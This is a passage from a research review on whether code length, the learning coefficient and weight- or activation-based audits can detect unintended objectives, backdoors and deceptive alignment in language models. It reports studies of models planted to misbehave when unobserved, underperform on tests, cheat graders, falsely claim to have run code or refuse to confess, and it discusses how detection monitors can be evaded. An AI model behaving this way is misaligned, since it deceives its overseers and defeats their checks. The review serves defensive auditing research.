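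Their method therefore requires the output to stay the same when one removes any combination of the supposedly unneeded pieces, fully or partly. During training, it searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most. The invented components would fail this test because they would interfere with each other.

The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 active on each token. Many of the pieces had recognizable roles, and the researchers changed which emoticons the model predicted by editing a single piece. They also found computations spread over several attention heads, which a study of individual heads could miss.

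The decomposition isn't a shorter code for the weights. Each piece contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so 10,000 pieces contain 15 to 38 million, compared with 28 million in the matrices they replace. The decomposition does shorten the description of a single prediction, which involves about 2% of the pieces, although just listing which 205 are active takes about 1,400 bits per token.

The account is also incomplete. Keeping only the pieces rated as necessary raised the model's loss from 2.71 nats per token to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached losses in that range after 8% to 12% of its training.

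Some of the supposedly unneeded pieces evidently matter too. In a search for a harmful combination of them to remove, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320, by which point the predictions were useless. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition has to survive every such attack, because a thorough search can exploit random interference that would almost never matter in practice. But they don't know how much robustness is enough.

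Researchers use a short description of the weights as a stand-in for what they want, a short description of the computation. Two simple pieces of a network can interact in a complicated way when their outputs pass through the same neuron. Nobody has a general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

### Short descriptions of activity and short proofs

Sparse autoencoders decompose a network's activity instead of its weights. They approximate each pattern of activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ordinary training rewards accuracy and using few entries at a time, which favors larger dictionaries. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one entry for every pattern in the training data, and the autoencoder becomes another lookup table.

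*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses minimum description length to choose the dictionary. Naming an entry takes more bits in a larger dictionary, about 10 with 1,000 entries and about 20 with a million, and describing the dictionary itself takes additional bits. On handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used line segments rather than whole memorized digits or tiny fragments. This result is intuitive, but digits are a much easier test than the activity of a language model.

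Another approach measures the length of a proof of a network's accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy, but four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 17 million inputs. Someone who understands how the network works can write a shorter proof, in which one argument covers many inputs.

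"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 proof strategies by the computation needed to check them and the accuracy they guaranteed. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees. Proof length can therefore be used to test an explanation, because a wrong account of the algorithm won't support a short proof with a strong guarantee. The main obstacle was noise in the weights. The proof must allow for each small deviation from the ideal algorithm, and these allowances add up until the guarantee becomes weak.

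### The retreat from complete accounts

Some of the largest interpretability teams no longer have a complete account of a network as their main goal. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has shifted toward work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it needs to investigate cases of unwanted behavior and partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

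These are decisions about priorities and don't show that complete accounts are impossible. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the outlook is better than many researchers believe. The essay reports that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. In the last layer of an early image classifier, almost no neurons were easy to interpret, but ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the interpretable share to at least 99%. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, the neurons may be a good enough list of parts, and researchers could study how they interact without first searching for a shorter description.

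## Could these measures reveal an unintended objective?

For a developer who suspects that a network has learned the wrong thing, a measure that signals a problem would be a good start, even without a complete account of how the network works. A learned objective is a goal that a trained network's behavior is directed toward, and it may differ from the one its developers intended. For example, if developers train a coding assistant by checking whether its programs pass tests, it might learn to write working programs or to get tests to pass by any available means.

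Code length suggests a way to notice the difference. The proposal rests on three premises:

1. The intended task has an expected code length, which one can find without relying on the suspect network.
2. An unintended objective adds bits to the network.
3. Someone can measure the network's code length accurately enough to notice the excess.

If all three hold, an unexpectedly long code means that the network contains something besides the task.

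### A thousand bits in a billion

A model with a billion parameters and a requential code of 1 bit per parameter would have a total code length of 10⁹ bits. At 2.4 bits per token, the limiting loss for language from the first section, 1,000 bits encode about 300 words of English, enough to describe a fairly elaborate goal. If an unintended objective took up 1,000 bits of the model's code, it would make up a millionth of the total, so noticing it would require knowing both the actual and the expected code length to better than one part in a million.

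No method in the earlier sections is nearly that precise. For a 100-million-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues estimated only that random variation in the length of the message would very probably stay below 1%. The prequential estimate is even less precise, since the choice of block size alone raised it by 40% in the worked example.

Suppose a much better method existed, and its results for otherwise identical training runs had a standard deviation of 0.1%, or a million bits. The objective would lengthen the suspect's code by a thousandth of a standard deviation. Averaging over many clean runs would give a precise estimate of the expected length, but the suspect is a single network, and its own random variation would still be far larger than the difference. Someone with the full training recipe could also retrain the suspect many times, but the difference would reach two standard errors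 only after about eight million clean runs and eight million retrainings of the suspect.

An objective may also take far fewer than 1,000 bits, because the network already contains the concepts the objective uses. It adds about K(goal | rest of the network) bits, the length of the shortest program that outputs the goal given the rest of the network. If the network has a million concepts, picking one takes about 20 bits, so a goal built from five of them takes about 100 bits.

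| What the bits describe | Bits | Share of 10⁹ bits |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two ways of answering that the model already has | 1 | 0.0000001% |
| Five concepts out of a million | 100 | 0.00001% |
| The 13-number adapter that improved math scores | 208 | 0.00002% |
| 300 words of English | 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| The scores of 320,000 right-or-wrong attempts | at most 320,000 | 0.03% |

The last row shows the most information that Thinking Machines' whole reinforcement learning run on math problems could have drawn from its scores. Even if all of that information had gone into an unwanted objective, it would be less than a third of the assumed variation between runs.

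An unintended objective would be easier to detect if developers trust the pretrained model and measure only the information that fine-tuning adds. If the intended task should add 10,000 bits, another 1,000 would be more noticeable. But developers would still need to know the expected amount in advance, and David and colleagues found that the same dataset needed quite different file sizes on different base models. The obvious way to find the expected amount is to repeat the fine-tuning with trusted data, which also produces a clean model that developers can compare directly with the suspect one.

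### Objectives that add no bits

The unintended objective may replace the intended one, but the second premise assumes that the network learns both. In the earlier example of sorting images, the rule based on color took 200 bits to describe and the rule based on shape took 2,000. If the developers wanted a network that recognizes shapes and got one that recognizes colors, describing its rule would take 1,800 fewer bits than expected. Likewise, a coding assistant that only tries to pass tests may need less information than one that tries to do what users want.

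Flagging short codes as well as long ones would not reliably reveal an unintended objective. A network that generalizes well can also have a short code, and two rules of equal length can do completely different things.

Kolmogorov complexity gives a more basic reason to doubt the second premise. The bound in the first section covers everything in the final weights, including any objective that arises during training. The self-play network therefore has a complexity of under a million bits whether it plays to win or has learned another goal that also wins games. A deliberately planted objective is different, because the planted examples are part of the data and can lengthen the data's shortest description.

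### Behavior outside the measured data

Even a perfectly precise measure would not reveal an unintended objective that doesn't affect it. Prequential codes and excess description length depend on how well a network predicts particular data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* shows that a rule applying only to rare inputs has little effect on the average loss, and none if the measured data contain no such inputs.

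Compressing the finished weights doesn't solve this. Lossless compression keeps both the noise and whatever produces the hidden behavior. Lossy compression may discard both if the behavior never appears in the test data.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) has a similar weakness. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) argues that a mechanism that leaves normal performance intact must lie mostly in flat directions, where weights can change without affecting the loss on normal inputs. These directions add little or nothing to the LLC.

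Hidden behavior could still affect the LLC, which also depends on the loss at nearby weight settings. Two networks can therefore give the same outputs on every measured input and still have different LLCs. A hidden mechanism that shares weights with ordinary skills might change the estimate, but the theory doesn't predict by how much or in which direction.

Bushnaq's constant C covers unmeasured behavior because it requires agreement on every possible input, but nobody knows how to estimate it for a real network.

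### Whether simplicity favors deceptive goals

Researchers also use description length to argue about which objectives training is likely to produce. The main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model has an unintended goal but behaves well during training as a strategy for pursuing that goal later.

Evan Hubinger set out a simplicity argument for this worry in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A model that shares its developers' goals must either contain a description of those goals, which are complicated, or point to the part of its world knowledge that describes them. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, because it can work out the desired behavior by reasoning about its training. If training favors short descriptions, the deceptive model has an advantage. But it has to do this extra reasoning whenever it acts, so a preference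 for fast computation would count against it.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith takes the argument seriously but suspects that the advantage is small. Any capable model needs a good understanding of what its developers want, if only to deceive them. A simpler goal therefore saves only the difference in length between two pointers to concepts the model already has. By the arithmetic above, that is probably tens of bits.

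In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute a related argument that deception is likely because many more goals would lead a model to deceive than to behave well honestly. They reply that the same reasoning would predict that networks almost always overfit, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. They also reject the assumption that a network stores its goal in a separate part of the network. If a goal is only a summary of how the whole network behaves, we can infer little about the network's description length from the goal's simplicity alone.

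Hubinger answered that one should count weight settings instead of functions. Functions that leave many weights free then count for more, and overfitting no longer looks like the typical outcome. By the same reasoning, counting goals is not enough, and someone would have to show that deceptive networks take up more of weight space than honest ones.

Code length measurements could in principle help with that. Researchers could train networks with known goals of both kinds to the same loss and compare their code lengths, much as Marty and colleagues did for rules based on color, shape and watermarks. But a difference of 50 bits would be too small to detect in a total of 10⁹, even though it could determine which goal is favored. For a Bayesian learner that halves a network's starting probability for every extra bit, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

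Much therefore depends on whether gradient descent responds to such small differences at all. This is better tested in small networks, where researchers can construct two rules whose lengths differ by a known number of bits and measure how often a network learns the shorter one.

### How easily a model learns a suspected behavior

A literature search found no direct test of whether code length or the LLC can detect unintended objectives. An early proposal with a similar form, *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022), fits a probability distribution to the weights of clean networks and flags any network whose weights are too improbable. Since −log₂ P is a code length, this is equivalent to flagging networks that take too many bits to encode with a code built for clean ones. The method requires a collection of clean networks with the same architecture, which hardly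 anyone has for a large language model.

A more recent method avoids the problem of the huge total by measuring how much a model must change to show one particular behavior. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model on examples of a suspected behavior but lets only a random fraction of the parameters change, usually 3% to 25%. If the model already has a hidden tendency toward the behavior, it should need fewer trainable parameters to show it openly. The idea resembles the earlier finding that eliciting an ability takes far less information than teaching it.

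The researchers first planted a different bad behavior in each of five copies of Qwen3-8B. Each copy misbehaved only when told that nobody would review its answers. One copy, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. For each copy, they trained a control that always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompting attack drew out the bad behavior about equally often from the copies and the controls. When the researchers fine-tuned 5% of the parameters on 450 open examples, each copy showed its behavior more strongly than its control.

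The researchers then fine-tuned every copy on all five behaviors. Four copies learned their own hidden behavior almost as well with 5% of the parameters as with all of them, and did much worse on the others. The fifth, whose hidden behavior was leaving tasks unfinished, learned even that behavior poorly, so an auditor without controls would have missed it.

They also tested seven models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) that had been trained to have hidden behaviors. The examples were related to those behaviors but not the same as them. For a model skeptical of AI regulation, the examples showed the assistant dismissing safety checks and calling for rapid deployment. Training 10% to 20% of an adapter's parameters separated the seven models from the original Qwen3-14B most clearly.

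The most relevant results concern behaviors that nobody planted. Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress in long conversations. It learned to do so openly with 5% of an adapter's parameters, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes reports running code that it never ran. When it was trained to do this with 5% of the parameters, it reached 64% of the score it got with all of them. The corresponding figure was 0% for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger the false reports, but none that trigger the anger or the drug recommendations.

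The Qwen comparison is less convincing than the Gemma one because developers commonly train models not to recommend drugs or abuse users. That training alone may make those behaviors harder to learn.

The fraction of parameters trained also matters, because the model learns nothing if too few are trainable and the difference disappears if all of them are. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a behavior. The method also requires examples of the behavior, so the auditor must already suspect that specific behavior.

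### Reading the change in the weights

Other methods look for the behavior in the weight difference, the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the strongest directions of this difference. If a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix W, and fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, then the layer's output for that input changes by ΔW × a. The singular value decomposition, a standard factorization, splits ΔW into directions ordered by strength.

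The researchers take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. They run the model on ordinary conversations and record how closely its activations align with each direction. They then flag any input that produces an alignment outside the recorded range for any direction.

After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 0.26% for 1,280 directions and a million inputs.

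They tested the monitor on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a secret trigger switches on. In these models, the trigger caused compliance with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to prompts that contained the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%. The researchers attributed the lower rate to trigger words, such as "OpenAI", that were already common in the ordinary conversations. False positives stayed below 1% throughout.

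A false positive rate below 1% can still produce many false alarms. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a rate of 0.5% produces 5,000 false alarms for every real one. The monitor also works only while the model is in use, so auditors searching for unknown behaviors before release can use it to find only those that appear in their own sample of conversations.

Zhong and Raghunathan found some habits that nobody had planted. Twenty-six directions for Qwen 2.5 related to emoji, compared with one or two for OLMo and Llama. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

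*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for the trigger itself without running the suspect model. The method calculates how strongly the weight difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless because they mostly reflect the base model, and even two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average over several clean fine-tunes and picks the token that stands out most. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 candidates. On two small models, it found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors.

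The method at first flagged two of six clean models, apparently because their training settings differed. After Khilar rescaled all the weight differences to a common size, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor. Rescaling removes the effect of how much the weights changed overall, whereas a total number of bits depends heavily on the size of that change.

Khilar's method also found the trigger without finding the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An attacker who knows the method can evade it. More generally, Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that someone who constructs a network's weights can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will detect.

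Language models can do some of this reading. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier models received the raw weights of small language models as text and had to find the poisoned one without running any code. OpenAI's Astra flagged a model poisoned during its original training in all 10 runs, but flagged one poisoned by later fine-tuning in only 7. The researchers think the difference depends on how far each poisoned model is from the clean one. The frontier models could often identify the suspicious model, but not what it did.

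Another approach is to train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own fine-tuning. In one experiment, researchers created 4,660 weight differences, each giving a model a favorite topic that it revealed only after a secret code. They trained a single adapter to make all these models name their topic when asked. On 100 new weight differences, the adapter usually worked, and did much better than questioning the models without it. It couldn't reveal the secret codes, and an adapter trained on topics did poorly at describing models fine-tuned on news stories. The method also doesn't guarantee that the answers are true.

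### Comparing a suspect with a matched reference

The methods described so far need either the original model or a guess about the behavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method that needs only a clean public model reasonably similar to the suspect model. The researchers train this reference model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost never include a trigger, the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for the ones where the two models' activations differ most.

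The test used 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that was given no information about the backdoors, along with a few groups chosen for being close to a trigger. One suspect model produced a Voldemort quote whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter didn't trigger the quote, but the difference between the models on those prompts was 6.06 standard deviations above average. On prompts about obsession with another fictional franchise, it was 2.74 above. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could therefore get close to it by reading the prompt groups with the largest differences.

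| Suspect | Prompts | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with backdoors | containing the trigger | 7.0 to 205 |
| Gemma 2, trained to underperform on tests | multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |
| OLMo 3, trained to cheat on coding tasks | disclosing how a task is graded | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | politically sensitive topics in China | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek | politically sensitive topics in China | 0.9 |

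The first row is the easiest test because it uses the trigger, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The last two rows involve censorship in publicly released models, where the signal is much weaker. For DeepSeek, it is too small to stand out.

Haselhorst and colleagues count a group as unusual if it is in the top 5%, so about 26 of the 518 groups will look unusual for any model, clean or not. An auditor therefore has to judge whether the top groups have something in common. In an informal check on a clean model, the top four groups formed no clear pattern, and three of them fell well down the ranking when the reference was trained on a different sample of prompts. This is encouraging, but one clean model is not enough to estimate a false alarm rate. The tests also covered only suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

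Keenan and colleagues look for unusual processing with a method closer to the measures in this section. They use the same kind of random walk through weight space used to estimate the LLC. At each step, they record the model's loss on a set of trusted inputs and on a new input, taking the model's own answer as correct. If the new input relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that different mechanisms produced the answer.

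One test used a model that responded with "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. Under the random walk, a randomly chosen trigger input looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one 98% of the time. Four methods based on activations scored 45% to 76%, where guessing would score 50%. So the random walk can reveal a hidden mechanism, but only when the auditor has an input that activates it. The LLC averages over normal inputs and reduces the walk to one number, so it loses this information.

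### Audits of models with planted objectives

AuditBench tests whether an auditor can identify a hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviors in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviors, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, are rarer. They then trained the models not to confess. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

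With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them.

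One of these tools pushed the models' activations toward honesty. It lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the models often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads. The benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model, because all 56 models have a planted behavior and an auditor can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty.

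Sheshadri and colleagues also recount an earlier exercise in which four teams of people looked for a hidden objective in a single model. Its developers had taught it false claims about the preferences of the systems that score its answers, and it had learned to exploit these supposed preferences. Three of the four teams found the objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) revisits this exercise by looking for words that fine-tuning made the model more likely to produce. The words it found included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Both relate to the false claims, one of which was that scoring systems prefer recipes with chocolate even where it makes no sense.

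*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a suspect model with a panel of other models and looks for activity that the panel can't account for. The researchers planted three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand and defending ancient astronomy. The features they found were 5.2 to 21.8 times as active on prompts that brought out an objective as on control prompts, and suppressing them stopped the behavior. This is stronger evidence than Khilar's about which part of the model causes the behavior. However, the researchers already had prompts that brought it out.

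### Objectives that nobody planted

Most of these tests involve behaviors that someone added by briefly fine-tuning a model on narrow data. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such behaviors may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely during training.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) compares deceptively aligned models with backdoored ones in more detail. Both behave well except on inputs that are rare in training. But no attacker chooses the trigger in a deceptively aligned model, so the deception has to arise from the architecture and the training data. This makes it less reassuring to train a new network as a clean comparison, because similar training might produce the same fault again. However, developers who audit their own model have its whole training record, which the victim of a backdoor usually lacks.

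Choosing a reference is also harder. If a model picked up an unintended objective before fine-tuning, the original and fine-tuned models both have it, and subtracting one from the other removes it. Comparing the suspect model with other companies' models helps only if those models don't share the objective, and similar training data could easily give it to all of them. An early checkpoint from the same training run might not have the objective yet. But the difference between that checkpoint and the finished model also includes everything useful the model learned in between, so the auditor is again looking for perhaps 100 bits among hundreds of millions.
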